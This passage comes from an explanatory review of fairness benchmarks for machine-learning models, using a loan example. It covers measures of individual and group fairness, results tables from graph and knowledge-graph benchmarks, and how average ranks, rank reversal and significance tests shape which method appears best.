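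More recent work has looked at who loses when methods improve group fairness. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for the other. Likewise, in the loan example, two applicants in B gain loans and two in A lose them. Results by group don't show whether the bank still lends to people just like the two who lost loans. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) examines whether methods for images and multimodal models can narrow gaps without reducing performance for any group. *FairSelect* (2026) combines methods at several stages, on synthetic and clinical data. Combinations generally improved fairness more than single methods, but the effects depended strongly on context.

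Benítez-Peña and colleagues say that individual fairness is rare in applied work because a similarity measure is hard to specify. A benchmark of individual fairness needs a defensible measure for each dataset, whereas a benchmark of group methods needs only a column that records each person's group. The choice of similarity measure could also change how the methods rank.

### Changing only the sensitive attribute

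One way around this difficulty is a measure that needs no distance. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, compared 13 approaches to fair classification in 18 variants and included a measure called individual discrimination:

individual discrimination = share of people whose prediction changes when only their sensitive attribute changes

It turns the pass-or-fail test of changing an applicant's group into a number, the share of applicants whose decision would change. For the twenty applicants, that share is zero under the single threshold. With thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B, it is 35%, assuming that a change of group leaves applicants' scores alone. The four people in A and three in B who score at least 0.50 but less than 0.70 would get the opposite decision in the other group.

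Islam and colleagues reviewed 34 definitions of fairness, seven of which concern individuals. Three of the seven require a detailed causal model, and two require a similarity measure. The researchers left out all five because these extra assumptions were impractical for their experiments. They also point out that two earlier comparisons, including one by Friedler and colleagues, had no individual measure.

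Anyone can compute the individual discrimination measure without first agreeing on which people count as similar. But a model that never receives the sensitive attribute always scores zero, even if it gives opposite decisions to two people whose incomes differ by a dollar. Methods that use the sensitive attribute only during training therefore have an advantage on this measure over methods that need it for each decision.

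In the study, methods that change only the outputs were the fastest and handled errors in the training data best. Methods that change the data or the training often missed their fairness targets when the training data contained errors.

### A benchmark with both kinds of method

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods built for group fairness and three built for individual fairness. All ten work on graphs, in which links connect people.

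| Dataset | People | Links | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,796 | 882,765 | Field of work | Region |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 729,129 | Field of work | Region |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 24,970 | Credit risk | Sex |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 | 200,526 | Default on a credit card | Age |
| Recidivism | 18,876 | 403,977 | Whether a defendant should get bail | Race |
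| AMiner-S | 39,424 | 52,460 | Research field | Continent |
| AMiner-L | 129,726 | 591,039 | Research field | Continent |

The Pokec data come from a Slovak social network, and the AMiner links join coauthors. In the other three datasets, the links join people with similar records. Dong and colleagues tuned each method by searching a grid of settings for the lowest loss on the validation set, then averaged three runs.

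Five of the group methods modify a graph neural network or its data. FairGNN trains the network against an adversary trained to recover the sensitive attribute. NIFTY penalises changes in the network's output when someone's sensitive attribute changes. EDITS alters the data to make the groups' features more alike, FairEdit adds or removes links, and FairVGNN hides features that reveal the sensitive attribute. The other two, FairWalk and CrossWalk, build on DeepWalk, an older technique that represents people using random walks along the links and ignores their recorded features. Both change the walks to visit the groups more evenly.

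The next table gives results for two datasets. AUC is in percent, so 50 is no better than chance, and the statistical parity gap is in percentage points.

| Method | German Credit, AUC | German Credit, gap | Recidivism, AUC | Recidivism, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | 67.4 | 32.4 | 84.6 | 8.5 |
| FairGNN | 52.9 | 14.2 | 92.9 | 7.5 |
| NIFTY | 62.9 | 0.3 | 85.6 | 7.9 |
| EDITS | 60.0 | 0.2 | 92.3 | 7.4 |
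| FairEdit | 56.3 | 3.2 | 82.0 | 7.4 |
| FairVGNN | 65.5 | 3.1 | 84.7 | 6.5 |
| Plain DeepWalk | 56.9 | 10.4 | 87.2 | 6.5 |
| FairWalk | 54.1 | 3.4 | 72.1 | 4.7 |
| CrossWalk | 51.4 | 0.4 | 82.9 | 5.1 |

Every group method had a smaller parity gap than its plain counterpart on every dataset where it ran. CrossWalk nearly closed the gap on German Credit, but its predictions there were hardly better than chance. FairVGNN cut the gap by about 29 points and lost only two points of AUC. On Recidivism, FairGNN and EDITS were more accurate than the plain network and slightly fairer to groups.

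### Three measures of individual fairness

Dong and colleagues scored the individual methods on three measures. The simplest adds up the differences between people's predictions and gives similar pairs more weight:

Lipschitz bias = Σᵢ Σⱼ S(i, j) · ‖ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ‖

Here S(i, j) is the similarity of two different people i and j, ŷᵢ is the prediction for person i, and lower values are better. Suppose three applicants have predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. Counting every pair in both directions gives a Lipschitz bias of 0.32. The Lipschitz bias is a total, unlike the smallest L in the Lipschitz condition, so it grows with the number of people and one bad pair barely affects it.

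For each person, NDCG@10 ranks everyone else by how similar their records are and again by how similar their predictions are, then measures how well the two rankings agree in the top ten places. A score of 100 means perfect agreement. The score falls if, for example, an applicant's closest match by record is only the fifth closest by prediction.

Group disparity of individual fairness (GDIF) is the same kind of group ratio as in the GraphGini tests, computed here from each group's Lipschitz bias. The ideal ratio is 1, which the published results evidently show as 100.

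A model can achieve a much lower Lipschitz bias by moving its predictions closer together, without changing NDCG@10, GDIF or AUC. If it halves every difference between predictions, the Lipschitz bias also halves, but the order of the predictions and the ratio between the groups stay the same. AUC doesn't change because it depends only on the order.

Each individual method puts one of these ideas into its training:

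- InFoRM adds a penalty based on the Lipschitz condition, so differences between similar people raise the loss.
- REDRESS penalises disagreement between the two rankings. It has to recalculate everyone's ranking in each pass through the data, which makes it slow.
- GUIDE penalises a difference between the groups' levels of individual unfairness, together with other fairness terms.

The table compares the plain network with each method on the measure it targets. A dash means that the method ran out of memory.

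| Dataset | Lipschitz bias, plain → InFoRM | NDCG@10, plain → REDRESS | GDIF, plain → GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 2,500,000 → 910 | 44.6 → 54.3 | 111.9 → 108.8 |
| Pokec-n | 5,500 → 3,400 | 37.0 → 48.5 | 232.2 → 110.6 |
| German Credit | 3,600 → 200 | 31.4 → 42.8 | 125.9 → 112.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 13,000 → 52 | 39.0 → 42.7 | 166.8 → 150.0 |
| Recidivism | 12,000,000 → 4,700 | 15.3 → 25.3 | 112.8 → 104.2 |
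| AMiner-S | 2,200,000 → 9,700 | 43.7 → – | 114.1 → 112.3 |
| AMiner-L | 32,000,000 → 98,000 | 37.8 → – | 112.7 → – |

Each method beat the plain network and the other two methods on the measure it was trained for, in every test where it was run. This is a useful check that the methods work, but a bank would learn more from their results on measures they were not trained for.

Methods designed for one measure of individual fairness had mixed results on the others. On German Credit, REDRESS nearly doubled the Lipschitz bias, from 3,600 to 7,000, and GUIDE raised it to 6,400. InFoRM made the groups' levels of unfairness less equal on the same dataset, raising GDIF from 126 to 137, and slightly lowered ranking agreement on Credit Defaulter. GUIDE came second on both measures it wasn't designed for on four of the seven datasets, so Dong and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants a general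 improvement. Someone who chooses individual fairness as a goal therefore still has to decide which version to pursue, as with group fairness.

The sizes of the improvements in Lipschitz bias are somewhat doubtful. The two Pokec datasets are about equally large and come from the same social network, yet the plain network's bias is about 450 times higher on one than on the other. For InFoRM on German Credit, the published average is 200 and the standard deviation is 700. Three values that can't be negative have a standard deviation of at most 1.73 times their average, so this can't be the ordinary standard deviation of three runs. The order of the methods on this measure is more believable than the exact figures.

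### What the individual methods did to groups

An appendix to the benchmark gives the individual methods' statistical parity gaps, in percentage points. The plain network's figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from separate runs.

| Dataset | Plain network | InFoRM | GUIDE | REDRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 10.19 | 4.74 | 15.81 | 16.35 |
| Pokec-n | 14.27 | 6.62 | 13.23 | 23.75 |
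| German Credit | 32.97 | 34.15 | 39.18 | 42.28 |
| Credit Defaulter | 20.51 | 25.97 | 17.34 | 10.84 |
| Recidivism | 8.56 | 7.57 | 4.58 | 2.01 |
| AMiner-S | 7.24 | 1.45 | 2.15 | – |
| AMiner-L | 6.57 | 2.12 | – | – |

All three methods widened the gap on German Credit and narrowed it on Recidivism. Across all datasets, the gap shrank in 11 of 18 cases and grew in the other seven. The equal opportunity gap moved in the same direction as this gap in every case except GUIDE on Pokec-n, where it rose from 17.5 to 20.5 points.

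This fits the theory that treating similar people alike closes a gap caused by inconsistent treatment but can preserve or widen a gap between groups whose records differ. The benchmark can't confirm that explanation because Dong and colleagues did not measure how far apart the groups were in each dataset. The earth mover's distance between the groups would be a natural measure to add.

German Credit is weak evidence for a conflict. InFoRM's increase of 1.2 points is well within the plain network's spread of 5.8 points between runs. REDRESS's increase of 9.3 points is harder to dismiss as noise, but the models were poor. About 70% of the people in this dataset have good credit, so predicting good credit for everyone would be more accurate than the plain network (67%) or the individual fairness methods (59% to 63%). Han and colleagues' ordinary model, which used no links, was 75% accurate and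 had a gap between the sexes of only 7 points. A bank that saw a gap of 33 points in a less accurate model would do better to change the model before looking for a fairness method. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that recent work judged German Credit, Adult and COMPAS unsuitable for fairness benchmarks.

Recidivism is a better test because the plain network was right 85% of the time, while always guessing the more common label would be right 62% of the time. But AUC fell as the parity gap shrank, from 82.5 for the plain network to 79.7 for InFoRM, 75.1 for GUIDE and 69.5 for REDRESS. A model that is worse at telling people apart often gives groups more similar results, so REDRESS's 2-point gap may be due as much to lost information as to similar treatment.

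Dong and colleagues computed group gaps for the individual methods but did not compute the three individual measures for the group methods. EDITS cut the group gap on German Credit from 32.4 to 0.2 points, but the results don't show whether it did so by treating similar clients differently. The benchmark therefore can't show whether group methods harm individual fairness, the direction of the conflict that Xu and Strohmer's theorems describe.

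Filling in those figures would not require new tools. *PyGDebias*, by Dong, Lei and colleagues, describes the software behind the benchmark. The software contains all ten methods and measures both kinds of fairness. Only three of its 13 methods target individual fairness, so a benchmark built from the available methods will tend to report more about group fairness.

*Stairway to Fairness* scored every recommender system it tested on both group and individual fairness. However, none of those systems was built for fairness, and the study's individual fairness measures don't account for how similar individuals are.

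### Larger graphs and different stopping rules

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) uses larger and more varied graphs than the earlier benchmarks. Sasaki objects that datasets such as Recidivism and Credit Defaulter are really tables to which researchers have added links between similar rows. Sasaki built three new datasets from Wikidata, YAGO and DBpedia, which are knowledge graphs, or databases of facts about people and things and how they relate. The largest dataset, from Wikidata, has 1.1 million people. The task is to predict a person's type of occupation. The sensitive attribute is sex in the Wikidata dataset and nationality in the other two.

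Sasaki compared an ordinary network with seven fairness methods, using four network designs and three rules for when to stop training. Sasaki tested the resulting 96 combinations on nine graphs with five data splits each, except where a method ran out of time or memory. FairGNN and NIFTY also appear in the older benchmark. Of the others that finished on the largest graphs, FairSIN adjusts the information that people receive from their neighbours, undersampling removes some of the training data, and FairDrop removes links that contribute to bias. The table shows accuracy and the statistical parity gap for one common network design.

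| Method | YAGO, accuracy | YAGO, gap | Wikidata, accuracy | Wikidata, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.9% | 24.4 | 67.1% | 2.0 |
| FairGNN | 66.5% | 18.8 | 66.5% | 0.2 |
| NIFTY | 71.3% | 23.1 | 67.8% | 5.4 |
| FairSIN | 71.1% | 22.1 | 73.0% | 21.1 |
| Undersampling | 69.5% | 23.6 | 72.2% | 19.5 |
| FairDrop | 61.6% | 12.5 | 66.7% | 2.0 |

Sasaki concludes that fairness methods sometimes raise accuracy and make predictions less fair. On Wikidata, FairSIN increased the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be politicians from 2 points to 21. But 67% of the labelled people in that dataset are politicians, and the ordinary network was barely more accurate than a model that calls everyone a politician, which would have no gap. A perfect model would have a gap of 56 points, because 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians. FairSIN's larger gap is therefore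 at least partly a result of better predictions.

In YAGO, the two nationality groups have almost the same share of people in politics, government, education or academia (47% and 49%), but the ordinary network's predictions for them differed by 24 points. FairDrop halved this gap but lowered accuracy by eight points.

Across the three knowledge graphs, more accurate combinations of method, design and stopping rule generally had larger parity gaps. The correlation between AUC and the parity gap was between 0.68 and 0.87, compared with −0.23 to 0.62 on the six older graphs. Conclusions from the older datasets that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly may therefore not apply to the knowledge graphs.

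The stopping rule matters because a network's fairness can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. In the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule accounted for 47% of the variation in the parity gap that Sasaki could attribute to the three choices, the fairness method for 49%, and the network design for 4%. Most benchmarks stop every method by the same rule, so their results depend on both the method and that rule.

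Sasaki's results can be used to check some of Dong and colleagues' figures. On Recidivism, the ordinary network's parity gap was 8.3 points in Sasaki's results and 8.6 in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. On Credit Defaulter, the gaps were 3.8 and 20.5 points, although both used the same basic network design and grouped people by age. About 78% of people in that dataset have the more common label, and Sasaki's network was right 78% of the time, so it probably gave nearly everyone the same prediction. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, GUIDE and REDRESS narrowed the Credit Defaulter gap to 17.3 and 10.8 points, both still far wider than the gap Sasaki found without any fairness method.

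All of Sasaki's fairness scores measure group fairness. The new graphs make the tests of group methods harder and more realistic, but there are still no individual fairness scores for those methods.

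## How rankings over several criteria are computed and what they show

A benchmark that scores four methods on five measures and five datasets produces 100 numbers. Averaging them directly doesn't make sense because the measures use different units. On Recidivism, for example, the plain network has a Lipschitz bias of about 12 million, a parity gap of 8.6 points and an NDCG@10 of 15, and only NDCG@10 is better when higher. Many benchmarks therefore convert scores to ranks before combining them.

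### Average rank step by step

1. Take one measure and one dataset, and order the methods from best to worst.
2. Give the best method rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Tied methods share the average of the places they occupy, so two methods tied for second each get 2.5.
3. Do the same for every dataset and average each method's ranks.
4. To combine several measures, average again, giving more weight to the measures that matter more.

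Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, write the second step as a formula:

rank = 1 + number of methods that did better + ½ × number of methods that tied

Here are the ranks for the statistical parity gap of the three individual fairness methods and the plain network in the graph benchmark.

| Method | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | German Credit | Credit Defaulter | Recidivism | Average |
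|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoRM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| GUIDE | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Plain network | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| REDRESS | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The ranks of four methods always average 2.5, and no method's average rank is far from that here. The averages also don't show how much each method's rank varied across the criteria. REDRESS always ranked either first or last, while GUIDE always ranked in the middle.

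Dong and colleagues used average ranks to see whether a method could satisfy several group criteria at once. They ranked the methods on the parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and the utility gap, which is the difference in model performance between groups. They excluded individual measures because few methods target them, and they excluded datasets on which methods ran out of memory. Only German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Recidivism had results for all seven group methods and both plain models. The table shows average ranks among those nine models, recalculated from the published scores.

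| Method | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairWalk | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| CrossWalk | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| FairGNN | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| FairEdit | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| EDITS | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Plain graph network | 9.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

CrossWalk ranks first on the parity gap and eighth of nine on the utility gap. The plain network ranks last on the first two measures and ties for first on the third. Dong and colleagues concluded that hardly any existing method can do well on all three criteria.

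### A ranking over both kinds of fairness

Dong and colleagues also published group gaps for the three individual-fairness methods, so we can rank those methods on both kinds of fairness. We calculated the averages below from the scores in their appendix, using the five datasets on which all four models ran.

| Measure | GUIDE | InFoRM | REDRESS | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bias | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
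| NDCG@10 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| GDIF | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the individual measures | 1.93 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 3.33 |
| Parity gap | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Mean of the group measures | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Each method has a perfect 1.0 on the measure it targets, so the order on individual fairness depends on how the methods did on each other's measures. GUIDE leads because it usually came second on the other methods' measures. Across the 25 combinations of measure and dataset, it never came last, but it came first only five times, always on GDIF, while InFoRM and REDRESS each came first nine times.

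To get one ranking, someone has to decide how much group fairness counts. If its share of the weight is w, then

overall rank = (1 − w) × individual mean + w × group mean

GUIDE is 0.33 of a rank ahead of InFoRM on the individual measures and 0.30 behind on the group measures. If w is the weight given to the group measures, the two methods tie when 0.33 × (1 − w) = 0.30 × w, which gives a w of about 53%. GUIDE leads below that weight and InFoRM leads above it. REDRESS and the plain network do not lead at any weight.

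GUIDE ranks slightly ahead of InFoRM under both of the obvious neutral weightings. If the two kinds of fairness count equally, GUIDE's average rank is 2.217 and InFoRM's is 2.233, where lower is better. If the five measures count equally, which gives group fairness 40% of the weight, the averages are 2.16 and 2.24.

GUIDE's narrower lead depends on a difference in GDIF much smaller than the variation between runs. On Recidivism, InFoRM came last with a GDIF of 112.90, just behind the plain network at 112.78, and InFoRM's standard deviation between runs was 8.66. If its GDIF had been 0.13 lower, InFoRM would have moved up a place, and its overall average with equal weights would have been 2.200, ahead of GUIDE.

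The rankings also depend on the choice and weighting of measures within each kind of fairness. If the utility gap is added to the group criteria, the plain network, which uses no fairness method, ranks first on them with 2.13, ahead of InFoRM with 2.40. GUIDE then leads overall until group criteria get 56% of the weight, InFoRM leads from 56% to 80%, and the plain network leads above 80%. Among the individual criteria, REDRESS would lead if NDCG@10 got more than about 52% of the weight and the other two measures shared the rest equally.

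Even with composite scores, the overall ranking can depend on how much fairness counts relative to performance. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) combines several measures into one score for performance and another for fairness. In its offline tests, training with a demographic parity constraint came first on fairness in all 16 scenarios but never on performance. Training with an equalised odds constraint came first on performance in 14 of the 16.

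### Adding or removing a method

A method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The next table shows the GDIF ranks of InFoRM and the plain network, with and without REDRESS included in the comparison.

| | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | German Credit | Credit Defaulter | Recidivism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoRM, all four models | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Plain network, all four models | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
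| InFoRM, without REDRESS | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Plain network, without REDRESS | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |

InFoRM ranks above the plain network when REDRESS is included in the comparison and below it when REDRESS is left out, although neither model's scores change. On Pokec-n and Credit Defaulter, REDRESS scored between them, which put the plain network one place further behind InFoRM. The plain network has a better GDIF than InFoRM on three of the five datasets.

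Economists and decision theorists call this rank reversal. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces the debate to 1983, when Belton and Gear showed that, in a popular method for making decisions with several criteria, adding an irrelevant option could reverse the order of existing ones.

Adding a model often changes the order of existing ones in large benchmarks too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on 57 school and professional subjects. In 44 of them, adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of some of those 15. In world history, the added model, Llama-2, was less accurate than all 15, yet its addition dropped Claude-3-Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus fell a place on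 speed.

A researcher can exploit this by adding weak versions of their own method. Suppose a new method and an old rival each win on half the datasets, so their average ranks are equal. The researcher then adds two weaker variants of the new method. The rival still finishes one place ahead of the new method on the datasets it wins, but it finishes three places behind on the others, because the variants also beat it there. The new method's average rank is now one place better than the rival's. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues changed the order of two leading time-series classifiers on 108 datasets by swapping one weakened variant for another.

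One remedy is to compare methods in pairs. Under majority comparison, one method beats another if it does better on more of the measures, and no third method can affect the result. But majority comparisons can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that with three or more options, any rule that always combines the rankings from each criterion into a consistent overall ranking must either let one criterion dictate the result, sometimes rank an option below another that is worse on every criterion, or let the order of two options depend on how a third is ranked. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. If the methods can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one method highest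 and the others lower the further they are from it on either side, majority comparisons are consistent. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings they checked.

Majority comparison gives no cycles for the four graph models either, but it gives different winners. When the five measures count as equal votes, InFoRM beats every other model on both Pokec datasets, the plain network does on German Credit, and REDRESS does on Credit Defaulter and Recidivism. GUIDE has the best average rank but doesn't beat every other model on any dataset. Average rank rewards a method that is reliably second, which may suit a bank that plans to use one method on many tasks. A bank with a single task would do better to look at the results for the dataset most like its own.

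Ranks are harder than average scores to game by training on a benchmark's test data. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to reach first place. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks for a leaderboard using average scores and 22 for one using the mean win rate, which gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties. A huge gain on one task can greatly raise a model's average score, but it can raise the model's rank on that task only to first. These calculations hold the set of competing models fixed, so they don't cover manipulation by adding weak variants.

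### What ranks leave out

Ranks discard the size of differences. On Credit Defaulter, Lipschitz bias was 52 for InFoRM and 4,200 for GUIDE, about 80 times as high. It was 12,000 for REDRESS and 13,000 for the plain network. The methods in each pair are one place apart in the ranking. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues note that if one method loses slightly to another on 90% of tasks and wins by a large margin on the other 10%, average rank strongly favours the second method, although many people would prefer the first.

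Rankings also leave out the spread between runs. The plain network's 13,000 has a standard deviation of 7,000, so another three runs might well put it ahead of REDRESS. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) partly addresses this by colouring each cell of a results table by rank and printing the underlying value in it, so readers can see which ranks are nearly tied. The paper's rankings of five methods also change with the kind of bias in the data. A method based on counterfactual utility ranked well when the outcomes were biased and worst when a feature was a biased stand-in for the quality that mattered.

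When two measures overlap, a ranking that uses both can count the same consideration twice. The parity gap and the equal opportunity gap put the four graph models in the same order on four of the five datasets, so including the second adds little information but doubles the weight of whatever they share. *Software Fairness Dilemma* likewise found that its three measures of the gap between groups tended to rise and fall together, so a method's good results on all three may be closer to one success than to three separate ones.

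The gap between two groups can shrink because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse, and the size of the gap doesn't show which happened. *Software Fairness Dilemma* distinguished between the two. It tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each with a single sensitive attribute, and ran each of the 256 cases 20 times.

| Change in the rate of favourable predictions | Significant rise | Significant fall | No significant change |
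|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 7.4% of cases | 52.0% | 40.6% |
| Unprivileged group | 64.1% | 3.1% | 32.8% |

The study calls this pattern zero-sum, though the gains and losses need not be equal. Earlier research on images and text had found that methods often closed gaps by making results worse for everyone.

Ranking the eight methods by gap size would not show whether a method narrowed the gap by lowering the rate of favourable predictions for privileged groups or by raising it for unprivileged ones. Before any correction, these rates averaged 48.9% and 34.8%. Reweighting the training data changed them to 44.6% and 38.5%. FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data and removes labels it identifies as biased, changed them to 46.2% and 39.7%. Reweighting would rank slightly higher because it left a gap of 6.1 points, compared with 6.5 for FairSMOTE. But more than half of reweighting's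 improvement came from lowering the privileged groups' rate, while about two-thirds of FairSMOTE's came from raising the unprivileged groups' rate.

Lenders can't always choose the second kind of improvement, because more loans may mean more defaults. In another test, the study applied its most advanced method only to members of the unprivileged groups. Their results improved, and the privileged groups' results stayed the same. The overall rate of favourable predictions was on average only about one percentage point higher than when everyone was included. Whether this approach is individually fair remains an open question, since the bank would be using a different procedure for each group.

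### How tuning changes the winner

Rankings also depend on how the researchers trained each method. In the original Fair Fairness Benchmark, HSIC gave the best balance of accuracy and group fairness. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) used the same code to rerun the benchmark's seven methods on seven tabular datasets. They tried seven training settings per dataset, varying the network size, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and the batch size (how many people's records each step uses).

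On the Adult data, HSIC no longer led. DiffDP and the prejudice remover did as well as HSIC or better under other settings. DiffDP adds the parity gap to the training loss, and the prejudice remover penalises the link between predictions and the sensitive attribute. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually ranked highest failed to train properly, while adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, which had not stood out before, gave good fairness scores.

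Pooling datasets had also hidden a weakness of HSIC, which was not clearly the best method on two small datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this is because HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch, and the batches for these datasets were small. Most of the original benchmark's datasets were large, so their results outweighed those from the small ones in the overall comparison.

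They then kept only each method's best trade-offs across all settings, as a bank with time to tune would do. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and on German Credit all seven were. This comparison somewhat favors methods whose results vary widely, since they are more likely to have a few lucky runs. Still, it is good evidence that we can learn little about the methods themselves from small differences in rank after tuning.

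If methods have similar trade-offs, a user can choose between them based on other properties. On a large census dataset, DiffDP took 6 minutes 50 seconds to train and HSIC took 10 minutes 5 seconds. Ganesh and colleagues also measured ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes between models that perform about equally well. On Adult, it was 17% for an ordinary model, 28% for HSIC, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for adversarial debiasing. An applicant might care more about ambiguity than about a difference of half a rank, because with an ambiguous method the decision can depend on which of several equally good models the bank kept.

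### Alternatives to a single average

An alternative that needs no weights is to keep every method on the Pareto frontier. Ben-David and colleagues similarly suggest comparing imperfectly fair classifiers by partial orders, which can leave two classifiers unranked. But these comparisons often eliminate very few methods. InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE each have the best score on one measure on every dataset, so all three are always on the frontier. The plain network is off the frontier on Pokec-n, Credit Defaulter and Recidivism. Adding AUC as a sixth criterion puts it back on the frontier for two of these datasets, leaving only one of the 20 combinations of model and dataset eliminated.

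Minimum requirements rule out models faster. If a regulator requires a parity gap of at most 10 points, InFoRM is the only one of the four models that passes on either Pokec dataset. All four pass on Recidivism, so a bank could pick the most accurate, the plain network. None passes on German Credit or Credit Defaulter. An average ranking cannot produce this result, because some method always comes first. But a fixed limit treats near misses as failures. The plain network misses by 0.2 points on Pokec-z, and REDRESS misses by 0.8 on Credit Defaulter.

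A method that passed in a benchmark may also fail on new data. *BiMi Sheets* proposes standard information sheets that state whether a method can guarantee a fairness constraint. Ganesh and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the training loss does not guarantee that the constraint will be met. They also note that HSIC and LAFTR have theoretical limits on unfairness only for simpler models.

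Significance tests address a different problem, whether differences in rank could be chance. The Friedman test first checks whether the methods differ at all. For the parity gaps of the four graph models, its statistic is 0.6, and it would have to reach about 7.8 to be significant at the 5% level. If the test does find a difference, researchers often go on to compare pairs of average ranks. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

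z × √( m(m + 1) / 6n )

where m is the number of methods, n is the number of datasets, and z allows for the number of pairs. With four methods, z is 2.64, and with five datasets the required difference is 2.16 ranks. The formula is an approximation for more than ten datasets, so this is only a rough guide. Four of the 30 pairwise differences in the worked example are large enough, and every one involves a method on the measure it targets. The largest difference on either group measure is 0.6.

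Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, advise against this second step because its result also depends on which other methods are in the pool. In their example, A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, while B does the reverse. When A and B are tested directly against each other, there is no difference. When three more methods are added to the comparison, A and B have average ranks of 4.0 and 2.5, and the difference is significant under the mean-ranks test. In a comparison of real classifiers on 54 datasets, naive Bayes and a more elaborate version of it differed significantly in seven of the ten possible pools of four methods, but not in the other three.

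Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also partly reflects the size of the differences. Such tests have little power with five datasets. Even if one method won on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05. Researchers also cannot treat the 25 combinations of measure and dataset as 25 separate datasets, because the tests assume independent results.

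Trying many weightings is more useful when people disagree about priorities. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, does this. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) explain the method in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*. A computer draws a random set of weights, ranks the options, and repeats this thousands of times. It then reports how often each option took each place (the rank acceptability index) and the average of the weights that put each option first (its central weights).

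The worked example is simple enough to solve without simulation. If the weight on group fairness is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the results are:

| Method | Chance of first place | Average weight on group fairness when first |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 53% | 26% |
| InFoRM | 47% | 76% |
| REDRESS | 0% | – |
| Plain network | 0% | – |

A bank can use this table without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone involved thinks group fairness should get between a fifth and two-fifths of the weight, GUIDE ranks first throughout that range. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) applied the same idea to nine models that classify images of cells, using 5,000 random weightings of eight measures. But SMAA varies only the weights, so it would not show that InFoRM lost a place on Recidivism by 0.12, or that adding the utility gap helps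 the plain network.

### Reading a published ranking

Dong and colleagues recommend FairGNN to people who care about several kinds of group fairness. On the three datasets where all nine models ran, its average rank over the three group measures is 4.4, tied with FairEdit and behind FairWalk (3.6) and CrossWalk (4.3). A bank should look at the individual ranks before choosing FairGNN.

| FairGNN's rank among nine models | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Utility gap |
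|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Credit Defaulter | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Recidivism | 7 | 4 | 4 |

FairGNN's overall position depends on its strong result on Credit Defaulter. Without that dataset, its average rank would be 5.7, worse than the middle of the field. That result looks doubtful in the raw scores, where the parity gap averages 2.5 points over three runs with a published standard deviation of 5.6. FairGNN's AUC on the dataset was 56.7, not far above chance, whereas the plain network reached 62.6.

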